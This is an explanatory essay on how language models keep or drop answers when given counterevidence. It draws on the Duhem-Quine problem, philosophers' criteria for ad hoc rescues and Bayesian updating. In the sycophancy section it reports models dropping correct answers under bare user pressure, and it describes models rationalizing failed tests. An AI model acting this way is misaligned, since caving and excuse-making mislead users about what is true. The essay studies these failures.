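# How language models explain away evidence against their wrong answers

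## Why one contrary observation does not settle which belief is wrong

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are regularly given evidence against their own answers, such as a user's objection, a second calculation with a different result, or a failed test of their code. The model can then revise its answer, or it can keep the answer and explain the evidence away by assuming, for instance, that the test has a bug or that someone miscopied a figure. Such an assumption is sometimes true, in which case giving up the answer would be a mistake, but at other times it only protects a wrong answer. Scientists face the same choice whenever an experiment contradicts a theory, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how they should make it.

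### A pot that boils at 95 °C

Schools teach that water boils at 100 °C. Suppose a thermometer in a boiling pot reads 95 °C. The reading could mean that the schoolbook figure is wrong, or that the house is at high altitude, where air pressure is lower and water boils at a lower temperature.

Write H for the claim at issue, the *core claim*: water boils at 100 °C under normal atmospheric pressure. On its own, H implies nothing about this pot. To get a prediction, one has to add that the kitchen is near sea level, that the thermometer is accurate, that the water is pure and that it is really boiling. These additions are *auxiliary hypotheses*. Let A stand for all four together, and O for the prediction that the thermometer will show 100 °C. With → for "implies", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the argument runs:

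(H ∧ A) → O

¬O

therefore ¬(H ∧ A), which is the same as ¬H ∨ ¬A

The reading makes O false, so at least one of H and A is false. Since A is a conjunction of four statements, at least one of the five statements H, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ is false (¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ ¬A₃ ∨ ¬A₄). The reading excludes only one of the thirty-two ways to assign true and false to these statements, the one in which all five are true. An observation like this, which conflicts with the core claim and its auxiliary hypotheses taken together, is *counterevidence*. It refutes the core claim only for someone who already accepts every auxiliary.

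It is also never obvious that the list of auxiliary assumptions is complete. Hasok Chang's *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s on which the instrument-maker George Adams marked two boiling points. Water "begins to boyle" at about 204 °F (just under 96 °C) and "boyles vehemently" at 212 °F (100 °C). Someone who reads 95 °C may have taken the reading too early, when the water was only starting to boil.

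Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated it in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with an example from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that two interfering beams should then produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the beams, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to make his prediction, Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the experiment if the average potential energy measures brightness instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take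 out each wheel and examine it alone.

Duhem thought the difficulty was peculiar to theoretical physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. His version therefore covers beliefs about a kitchen or a piece of code. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) says that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. For example, a person who sees no brick houses on Elm Street can go on believing they are there by claiming to have hallucinated. Quine also held that no statement is immune to revision, so the auxiliary assumptions are as open to revision as the core claim.

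All this concerns what logic permits. Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* objects to arguments that draw conclusions from this about what is reasonable, as if a belief could not be faulted until someone had shown that it cannot possibly fit the evidence. A person who explains the observation away as a hallucination is logically consistent but may still be unreasonable. Logic doesn't rule out any of the replies to the thermometer, so any ranking of them has to rest on something other than logic.

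### Altitude and the special pot

A *rescue* is an attempt to save a core claim by adding or changing an auxiliary hypothesis. The altitude reply is a rescue. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the boiling point of water falls by just under 1 °F for every 500 feet of elevation. Colorado State University Extension lists 203 °F (95 °C) for 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres). So the reply works only if the kitchen is at roughly that height, which we can check on a map without using the pot or the thermometer. The reply also implies that water in other pots in the house will boil at about 95 °C. A check like this, which does not rely on the counterevidence that prompted the assumption, is an *independent test*. If the map shows that the house is by the sea, the rescue fails and the other statements are suspect again.

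A check on the thermometer is independent only if it does not assume the claim in dispute. Chang points out that makers calibrated standard thermometers on the assumption that water boils at 100 °C. Dipping a suspect thermometer in boiling water therefore cannot show that it is accurate, because the test relies on the same assumption.

Now suppose the reply is "this pot is special". It gives no cause, amount or direction. It would have fitted a reading of 90 °C or 103 °C just as well, and it has no consequences for any other pot. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, finds the same defect in the excuses of parapsychologists and astrologers, because there are "no constraints" on their use and they can explain away any result. Philosophers call such an explanation ad hoc, which roughly means that it has no independent support and no testable consequence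 beyond removing the conflict, though their exact definitions differ.

Pots do affect the boiling point, so the reply would need little repair. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one, and when Chang repeated the comparison he easily found differences of up to 3 °C between vessels. Someone could therefore say that the pot has a non-stick lining, which lowers the boiling point. That claim can be tested, and it explains little of the drop to 95 °C. In the University of Cambridge's *Experiment 2*, Chang's filmed comparison of vessels, water in a Teflon-coated pot reached a maximum of 99 °C, which leaves four of the five missing degrees unexplained. Chang also ran a check that the cook could copy, recorded in the University of Cambridge's *Experiment 3*. He had treated a glass beaker so that it repelled water,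 and the water in it boiled at a lower temperature than usual. To make sure that the water itself had not changed, he poured it into an ordinary beaker and boiled it again, and it boiled at the usual temperature.

### What it means for a model to hold an answer

Kim and Thorne (2024) apply the same argument to language models in *Epistemology of Language Models*. A scientific fact, auxiliary hypotheses and observation conditions together yield a prediction, and if an observation contradicts it, a model can deny any of them. Similarly, if a model says that its function is correct and a test fails, the error may be in the function, the test or the installation on which the test ran.

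The cook believes that water boils at 100 °C, but whether a language model believes anything is disputed. A purely behavioural definition of "holding" an answer leaves that dispute open. A model holds an answer if it gives the answer again on later turns of a conversation, or keeps acting on it in later steps of a task. This assumes nothing about an inner state. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly says that a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something. He concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that such an undemanding notion reduces claims about language models to mere description, but description is enough for studying whether a model keeps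 its answer after seeing evidence against it.

Some evidence also supports this description. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models sixteen differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In one domain, the model judged how likely a patient was to have chronic kidney disease and decided whether to order a test. They then fitted a single degree of belief, between 0 and 1, to each case and used it to predict responses they had left out of the fit. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less coherent. The fitted degree of belief also shifted as a model reasoned, so it is safer to attribute an answer to one conversation or run than to the model in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly describes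 model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

Much of the relevant behaviour now occurs outside conversation. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading what they return. The record of its steps, including any written reasoning, is its *trace*. Traces make it easy to see when a model persists with an answer or action, but a model can persist without defending its choice. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that had just made a tool call and received an error message. All six became more likely to write the identical call again, mostly because they could now copy its text from the transcript.

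*Self-correction* is a model's revision of its own earlier answer, whether unprompted or after feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes work by Li (2026) that divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. The Duhem-Quine problem arises at the second step, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not whether the fault is in the model's answer or in the test.

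### Two opposite errors

A model can protect a wrong answer against good evidence, or it can give up a right answer because of pressure or faulty counterevidence, which is called *caving*. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of caving and one of a model giving up a wrong answer it could have protected. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to "poet" when the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In the second, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then switches to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note on Bruch's concerto.

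Ma and colleagues measure the two behaviours on separate sets of questions. They report how often a model drops an initially correct answer under pressure that carries no new information, and how often it corrects an initially wrong answer once it has relevant evidence. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, the first by never changing an answer and the second by dropping every answer that is challenged.

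Real models are close enough to these caricatures that a one-sided test can mislead. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to factual questions and varied who made the suggestion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and its Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. That result alone makes Opus 5 look like the better judge, but when the suggestion came from a credible source such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's apparent good judgement was therefore a general reluctance to change its answer.

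Training can also make a model seem more reliable while making it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Ma and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, the rate at which it abandoned them on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on whether the evidence was presented as the user's own claim or as a reference note. An evaluator who measured only the first rate would have reported a success. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already found that training only for resistance destroys a model's ability to accept good corrections, and that training only for acceptance weakens its resistance.

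Abandoning correct answers and keeping wrong ones do not always trade off, so the rate of one error cannot stand in for the rate of the other. When told that it is wrong, the chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) abandons 22 to 32% of its correct answers and corrects only about 6% of its wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) traces part of the apparent trade-off to short replies. When models had no room to finish their reasoning, a single tendency governed both how often they abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones, but with more room it no longer did. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters and were challenged without being given any information, so larger models facing real evidence may behave differently.

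Even together, the two rates measure only whether the final answer is right. Shapira and colleagues argue that a revision should be judged by the support available to the model at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. The cook who says "this pot is special" may be right about the boiling point of water, but that does not make the reply better reasoned. *Principled updating* means keeping, weakening or dropping a claim according to the strength of the evidence, whichever side it favours. *Rationalization* means giving reasons for an answer that one would have kept whatever the evidence showed. On a single occasion, both can produce the same answer, even in the same words.

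That leaves open which rescues are legitimate, and how an observer could tell them from rationalizations using only a model's answers, stated reasons and trace.

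## What philosophers count as a legitimate rescue

Philosophers of science agree that some rescues are reasonable and others are not, but they disagree about what makes the difference. They have mostly debated episodes from the history of physics. In each of the four episodes below, an observation conflicted with a successful theory, and someone saved the theory by assuming something not yet observed.

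### Four rescues

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working independently, kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the large bodies in the solar system. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had given them.

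Mercury was also straying from its predicted path. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and astronomers called it Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

The third case concerns the ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light back and forth along two perpendicular arms of equal length L. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, and light travels at speed c, the round trip should take (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion and (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) across it. Rotating the apparatus should therefore have shifted the interference pattern, but Michelson and Morley found no shift of the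 expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which would make the two times equal.

The neutrino began as a way to save the conservation of energy. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, every electron from the same kind of nucleus should carry the same energy, but physicists measured a continuous range. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up strict conservation. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that a light, electrically neutral particle carries off the rest of the energy unseen. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, next to a nuclear reactor.

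### Testability

Karl Popper addresses the problem in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934). He grants that logic cannot forbid a rescue, so he proposes a rule of method. A new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the system rules out more possible observations than before. The Neptune hypothesis meets this condition. *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* (Votsis, 2016) points out that it implies disturbances in the orbits of other planets besides Uranus. An assumption that yields only the awkward observation fails the condition because it protects the theory from that observation without exposing it to any new test.

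Popper adds two provisos that apply to excuses such as "the instrument was faulty". He considers it harmless to assume that a measurement was an error if nobody can repeat it. If others can repeat the experiment, a scientist may reject it only on the basis of a counter-experiment. The cook may therefore dismiss a 95 °C reading that never recurs, but if the thermometer shows 95 °C every time, the cook has to test the thermometer before blaming it.

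Popper's example of an unacceptable rescue was the contraction hypothesis, which he thought had no testable consequences of its own. Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did. If an interferometer's arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the return times differ by 2(L₁ − L₂)/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) even with contraction, where v is the Earth's speed through the ether. That speed should vary as the Earth turns and orbits the Sun, so the interference pattern should drift over days and months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this drift and reported in 1932 that they had not found it. Popper later admitted his mistake in a footnote, but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity and so could still illustrate degrees of ad hocness.

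A more general difficulty is that testable content is easy to add. Votsis imagines someone who explains lightning by saying that Zeus throws thunderbolts when he is angry. If that person adds that falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.81 m/s², the combined hypothesis has plenty of testable content, but the explanation of lightning is no better. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, shows that auxiliary hypotheses can make any claim H appear testable. Take a testable statement R that one already believes. One must then also believe "not-H or R". This statement does not imply R on its own, but together with H it does, so H now appears to have a testable consequence. To rule this out, Popper would have to say which auxiliary hypotheses a test may use, and Scott finds that the obvious restrictions fail.

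Votsis tries to explain what is wrong with the Zeus hypothesis by examining how its parts relate. He calls a hypothesis "monstrous" to the extent that its parts are disjointed. Roughly, two parts are disjointed if they share no true consequences, the truth of one does not change the probability of the other, and together they imply nothing beyond what each implies separately. Thunderbolts and falling bodies are disjointed. Newton's laws and Neptune are not, because together they yield a path for Uranus that neither yields alone. Votsis does not offer this as a definition of ad hocness, and he concedes that his measure of monstrousness is impractical as it stands. The measure also does not rule out the contraction hypothesis, since contraction and the ether theory jointly yield Michelson and Morley's result.

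### New predictions and independent support

Popper's rule applies to one hypothesis at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Imre Lakatos radically revised Popper's way of separating science from non-science. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos judges research programmes that develop over years. A programme's *hard core* consists of the claims its adherents refuse to give up, which for Newtonians were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they may change. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian reconsiders how the atmosphere bends light, checks many other assumptions and may postulate an unknown planet. Lakatos sees nothing wrong with that, and he thinks it is also normal for scientists to simply set an anomaly aside.

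Lakatos asks whether the programme leads to the discovery of new facts. If its changes predict unexpected facts, and some of these predictions come true, the programme is *progressive*. If the changes only explain facts that others have already discovered, it is *degenerating*. Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc change. The first makes no new predictions. The second makes new predictions that observers have not confirmed. The third does not belong to the programme's own plan for solving problems, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. A rescue can avoid being ad hoc in one sense and still be ad hoc in another. The contraction hypothesis, for example, made a new prediction, but the prediction failed.

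Lakatos's standard takes time to apply, because a degenerating programme may recover. He set no deadline for recovery, so Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard never requires a scientist to abandon anything. It is also unclear what counts as a new fact. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a predicted fact is new if the theory's author was not trying to explain it. Votsis points out that if two scientists independently constructed the same hypothesis, and only one of them had the fact in mind, the hypothesis would be both ad hoc and not ad hoc. According to *State of the field*, a review of this debate, philosophers who still prize prediction now hold that successful prediction supports a theory better than accommodating known facts does, whereas Lakatos's followers had treated prediction as the only source of support.

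Grünbaum drew a different lesson from the contraction case. In 1976 he concluded that ad hoc hypotheses may well have consequences of their own, but that at the time nobody has evidence for those consequences, or somebody has already shown them to be false. This criterion, independent support, became the most popular among philosophers. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, thinks that it rules out some legitimate hypotheses and lets in some ad hoc ones. The Neptune hypothesis had no independent support until someone saw the planet, yet historians have found no sign that astronomers considered it ad hoc. A creationist's claim that God placed all fossils in the rocks to test our faith agrees with every fossil that anyone digs up from now on, but it is still ad hoc. A defender of Grünbaum can reply that another fossil is too similar to the earlier ones to count as independent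 evidence. Schindler has some sympathy with that reply, and it seems right. If so, independent support has to come from a different kind of evidence.

Jarrett Leplin made the most detailed attempt at a definition in 1975. Votsis lists five conditions, all of which a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc:

- *Experimental anomaly*: the observation conflicts with the theory, and the hypothesis removes the conflict.
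- *Justification*: the hypothesis has no other evidence, no other application and no independent theoretical support.
- *Tentativeness*: scientists have sufficient grounds neither for accepting it as true nor for rejecting it as false.
- *Consistency*: it agrees with accepted theory and with the essential claims of the theory it is meant to save.
- *Non-fundamentality*: the theory faces other problems that seem connected with this one, and a satisfactory solution to any of them must help with the rest.

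Grünbaum criticized this analysis a year later, and the last condition has remained the hardest to defend. Schindler objects that under this condition, no hypothesis can be ad hoc if the theory faces only one anomaly. Votsis rejects Leplin's assumption that scientists share a single concept of ad hocness. Even so, the last condition accounts for why a fix for one anomaly is more suspicious when several anomalies point to the same underlying fault, which the other criteria miss.

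### Simplicity

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) approached the matter through curve fitting. A sufficiently flexible curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it then fits the random errors in the data as well as the real trend and predicts new points badly, a problem called overfitting. Forster and Sober used Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, which scores a model by log L − k, with higher scores meaning better expected predictions. Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability of the data under the model when those parameters take their best-fitting values. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises log L by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

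This is why an excuse like the special pot, which one can adjust to fit any reading, is so weak. An extra planet is a much larger addition, with seven adjustable numbers (its mass and six that fix its orbit), but decades of observations of Uranus could provide enough evidence to justify it.

But Akaike's criterion was designed to recover a relationship obscured by random error, and many disputes about rescues have little to do with random error. Counting parameters can also give odd results. The contraction hypothesis adds no adjustable number, since the factor √(1 − v²/c²) is fixed, so by parameter count alone it looks better than the Neptune hypothesis. Physicists who complained about the contraction hypothesis were not objecting to its number of parameters.

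### Reasons from the rest of the theory

Lorentz came close to stating that objection. He had suggested that motion through the ether changes the forces between molecules just as it changes electric forces, which would make solid bodies contract. But he admitted that there was "no reason" to assume this. Einstein later called the hypothesis ad hoc. In 1915 Lorentz wrote to Einstein that it would have seemed less ad hoc if he himself had put more stress on the argument from molecular forces.

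Schindler takes this letter as evidence for his own account, on which a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. The theory that supplies the reason must have empirical support, since otherwise one could invent a second theory to justify the rescue. His model case is Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than 28° and 47° from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to stipulate that the centres of the smaller circles on which these planets moved always stayed in line with the Sun, though nothing else in his theory required it. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they must always appear near the Sun. The Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc on this account, because Newtonian mechanics gave astronomers a good reason to expect another mass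 once they knew how Uranus was moving.

The drawback is that the account favours whatever people already accept. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but no one could see this shift. Copernicus replied that the stars are much further away than astronomers supposed. Schindler classifies this reply as ad hoc because it clashed with the background knowledge of the time, but Copernicus was right. Schindler therefore treats ad hocness as a fault that other merits can outweigh.

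Scott's own criterion is stricter. She considers it ad hoc to accept a rescue unless the theory's core, the evidence and the auxiliaries that survive the conflict together imply that the rescue is true, or at least highly probable. Her main example is Franciscus Linus, a seventeenth-century scholar who denied that a vacuum can exist. When others showed him a tube of mercury with an apparently empty space at the top, he said that an invisible substance, the *funiculus*, filled the space and held the mercury up. But his theory and the evidence were also compatible with tiny holes in the glass or vapour rising from the mercury, so his choice was arbitrary. Linus could legitimately have investigated the funiculus as one possibility, or admitted that he had no explanation yet, but he was wrong to accept it.

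The distinction between considering a rescue and accepting it is valuable, but the formal criterion handles the case of Neptune poorly. Predicting the path of Uranus requires the masses of the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn, and the assumption that there are no other large bodies. These assumptions conflict with the observations only when taken together. Scott says that one must discard every member of such a set, because singling one out would be arbitrary. But the assumptions that remain no longer imply that Neptune exists. One could keep the masses because astronomers had other evidence for them. That gives the verdict Scott wants, but it brings back the independent support that she set out to do without.

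Schindler and Scott can also disagree about the same case. In 1900 Max Planck fitted the spectrum of a glowing body by assuming that energy comes in units proportional to a constant, h. Schindler considers this ad hoc because no theory of the time gave a reason for it. Scott does not, because Planck had to choose the value of h he did for his formula to agree with a law that already worked at some wavelengths.

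In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Smid instead judges a rescue by whether it explains the problem. In August 1951, several people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who holds that all bread nourishes could add "except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month". The exception is true, and any adequate theory has to allow for it, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. Saying that the bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus, would. Smid calls a solution ad hoc if it does not diagnose how the problem arose, or has no good explanation behind the diagnosis, when one could reasonably demand both. "This pot is special" also fails because it doesn't explain what went wrong.

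### Neptune and Vulcan

The table applies five of these criteria to the four cases. Where the philosophers have not discussed a case, the entry follows from their definitions.

| Criterion | Neptune | Vulcan | Contraction | Neutrino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently testable | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Popper first denied it | In principle, but not in practice for decades |
| New prediction came true | Yes, in 1846 | No | No | Yes, in 1956 |
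| Independent support at the outset | None | None | None | A second puzzle, which later found another solution |
| Good reason from accepted theory | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes for missing energy, less for a new particle |
| Implied by core, remaining auxiliaries and evidence | Yes, according to Scott | Yes, by the same argument | No | Only that something carries off energy |

The criteria conflict most over the neutrino. Pauli also hoped that his particle would solve a puzzle about the spin of nitrogen nuclei, but the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, solved it instead. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way to observe one. Someone who insisted on an early test would have rejected a true hypothesis. The hypothesis had some indirect support in the meantime, because Enrico Fermi built the neutrino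 into a theory that predicted how the energies of the electrons are distributed.

Neptune and Vulcan differ in only one row of the table. Le Verrier proposed both to save the same theory from the same kind of anomaly, and both times he gave up the same auxiliary assumption. Scott treats them as modifications of the same kind, and any criterion based only on what astronomers knew when he proposed them must classify them the same way. Astronomers later found Neptune but not Vulcan, so a legitimate rescue can turn out to be false. Conversely, Copernicus's claim that the stars are very distant was ad hoc by Schindler's standard but true.

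Vulcan also shows that a rescue can fit an accepted theory and still be false. Newton's theory gave Le Verrier good reason to expect a mass near the Sun, but the theory is slightly inaccurate there, and that error carried over into the rescue. In a similar case, some believers in the biblical date of creation respond to human-like fossils older than that date by saying that these creatures had no souls. Scott thinks these believers should abandon their theory, but she does not count the rescue as ad hoc, because their other commitments imply it.

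A rescue can also lose its legitimacy if its proponents keep modifying it after failed tests. This would have happened if Le Verrier's followers had responded to each failed search for Vulcan by claiming that the planet was smaller or closer to the Sun's glare. Scott discusses a view, related to remarks by Thomas Kuhn, on which a rescue is ad hoc if a failed test would only prompt another modification of the same kind. She rejects it as a definition because it does not clearly distinguish repeatedly adding planets from repeatedly adding epicycles (circles added to a planet's circular path). But the view does consider how proponents respond to a failed test, which examining a rescue at a single moment would miss.

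### What scientists say

Some writers doubt that "ad hoc" names a real property of hypotheses. The historian Gerald Holton found that when scientists reject a hypothesis as ad hoc, they describe it with words like "artificial" and "ugly". *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (Hunt, 2012) concludes that these judgements express individual taste and that the term is unhelpful, particularly since scientists can withdraw the label once new data come in.

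In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists online, 214 in the natural and 278 in the social sciences, along with 86 philosophers of science. All had a PhD or were studying for one. He first asked which gives a theory better evidence, correctly predicting new phenomena or explaining known ones. Among natural scientists, 54.7% chose new phenomena, 11.7% known ones, and 33.6% said both count the same. Philosophers answered almost identically. Only 36.4% of social scientists chose new phenomena, and 42.5% saw no difference.

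Schindler's second question was about using ad hoc hypotheses. About a quarter of respondents in each group said that scientists should never use them. Most natural scientists (54.2%) and social scientists (62.9%) thought them acceptable under certain circumstances. When Schindler asked which circumstances, these respondents most often said that the hypothesis should help to develop a new theory, be testable, have no alternative, or be used only temporarily. Some said that scientists should openly label it as ad hoc.

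Finally, respondents rated four possible marks of an ad hoc hypothesis on a five-point scale. These are the percentages who agreed:

| An ad hoc hypothesis … | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no independent empirical support | 60.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| has many free parameters | 54.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| is not testable | 50.9 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| does not cohere well with what we know | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.5 |

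The mark closest to Schindler's own account received the least agreement, although its wording mentions only "what we know" and leaves out the theory under threat. He argues that the survey counts against Hunt, because most scientists regard ad hoc hypotheses as less than ideal. That is fair, but the respondents showed little consensus about what makes them so. No mark was accepted by much more than two thirds of any group. The survey question also stated at the start that ad hoc hypotheses are introduced to save a theory from refutation, so respondents could not dispute that part. The participants were volunteers, and the survey recorded their opinions, which may differ from how they treat hypotheses in their own work.

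### Four questions to ask of a rescue

Every proposed definition has counterexamples, so it is more useful to treat the criteria as separate questions than to choose one. The Neptune hypothesis had no independent support at first, so failing one criterion does not make a rescue illegitimate. Probability theory offers one way to weigh the answers against each other, discussed in a later section. Suppose a language model writes a function, the function fails a test, and the model replies that the test is wrong.

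1. **Does the rescue have support of its own?** The failed test cannot supply it. Support could come from the specification, if it gives a different expected value from the one in the test.
2. **Does it predict anything new?** If the test contains a particular mistake, a correct function written by someone else should fail it too. "Something must be off with the test" predicts nothing so definite.
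3. **Does it fit the rest of what the model holds?** A model that relied on the same test a few steps earlier, when its code passed, needs a reason for distrusting it now. The reason should also explain how the failure came about.
4. **Does the model drop the rescue if its test fails?** If the other function passes, the model should withdraw the claim about that mistake and look at its own code again. Answering this question takes a record of what the model did next, whereas the other three can be asked as soon as it offers the excuse.

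## When probability theory says to blame the auxiliary hypothesis

A rescue may do well on some of these four questions and badly on others. We can use probability theory to weigh the answers together. It represents each belief by a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and gives a rule for updating that number after an observation.

### Bayes' rule

Write P(h) for the probability that someone gives to a core claim h before seeing some evidence e. This is the *prior* probability. P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e|¬h) is its probability if h is false. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* probability P(h|e), which h should have once the evidence is in:

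P(h|e) = P(e|h)P(h) / [P(e|h)P(h) + P(e|¬h)P(¬h)]

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds on h are P(h)/P(¬h), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × P(e|h)/P(e|¬h)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its function being correct, and a reviewer then reports a bug. This reviewer reports bugs in 80% of faulty functions and 10% of correct ones. The odds that the function is correct fall from 9 to 1.125 (9 × 0.1/0.8), which is a probability of 0.53. Evidence counts against a claim whenever it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

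### Sharing the blame

Suppose the function fails a test. Let h be the claim that the function is correct, with probability 0.9, and let a be the auxiliary hypothesis that the test is correct. Someone wrote the test in a hurry, so a has a probability of only 0.6. If h and a are independent, multiplying gives the probability of each combination. A correct function cannot fail a correct test, so after the failure, the probability that both are correct is 0. The other three probabilities increase in proportion so that they sum to 1. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with P(a) = 0.99.

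| Function | Test | Before, P(a) = 0.6 | After failure | Before, P(a) = 0.99 | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.54 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With P(a) = 0.6, the failure lowers h from 0.9 to 0.78 and a from 0.6 to 0.13. It is reasonable for the model to blame the test, although it should also be somewhat less sure of its function. The philosopher Michael Strevens published the general formula in 2001:

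P(h|e) = P(h)(1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h)P(a))

The numerator is the prior probability of the one remaining combination in which h is true, and the denominator is the total prior probability of all three remaining combinations. Swapping h and a gives the formula for the auxiliary.

The formula makes three assumptions. First, e is impossible if h and a are both true. Second, h and a are independent before e is learned (if they are not, P(a|h) replaces P(a)). Third, learning e changes the probability of h only as much as learning that h and a are not both true.

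The model could also have checked the test first, for example by comparing the test's expected values with examples in the specification. Suppose a correct test always passes this check and a wrong one passes one time in 66. Passing then raises the odds on a from 1.5 to 99, a probability of 0.99. After the same failure, the probability of h falls to 0.08 and that of a falls only to 0.91.

The model arrives at the same 0.08 even if it blames the test before checking it, because the result of the check depends on the test and not on the function. If the check instead proves that the test is wrong, h returns to 0.9. Running the failed test again changes nothing, since the model already knows that the function and the test are not both correct.

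### How well the alternatives explain the observation

The third assumption is the most restrictive, as a case from astronomy shows. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained why the Moon's motion was gradually speeding up, and astronomers celebrated. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

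Dorling (1982) showed in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that this reaction could be reasonable. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about tides a prior of 0.6, the same priors as for the function and the test. But in his calculation, the theory's probability fell only to 0.897, while the assumption's fell to 0.003.

The difference lies in the alternatives to Newton's theory. Most of them could not explain the speeding-up either, unless tides or something similar played a part. Dorling estimated that theories able to produce the effect unaided deserved only about a fiftieth of the probability that a scientist would give to all of Newton's rivals. Call this fraction r. It stands for the probability of the observation if h is false and a is true. If the observation is certain whenever a is false, then

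new odds on h = old odds × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(a) + rP(a))

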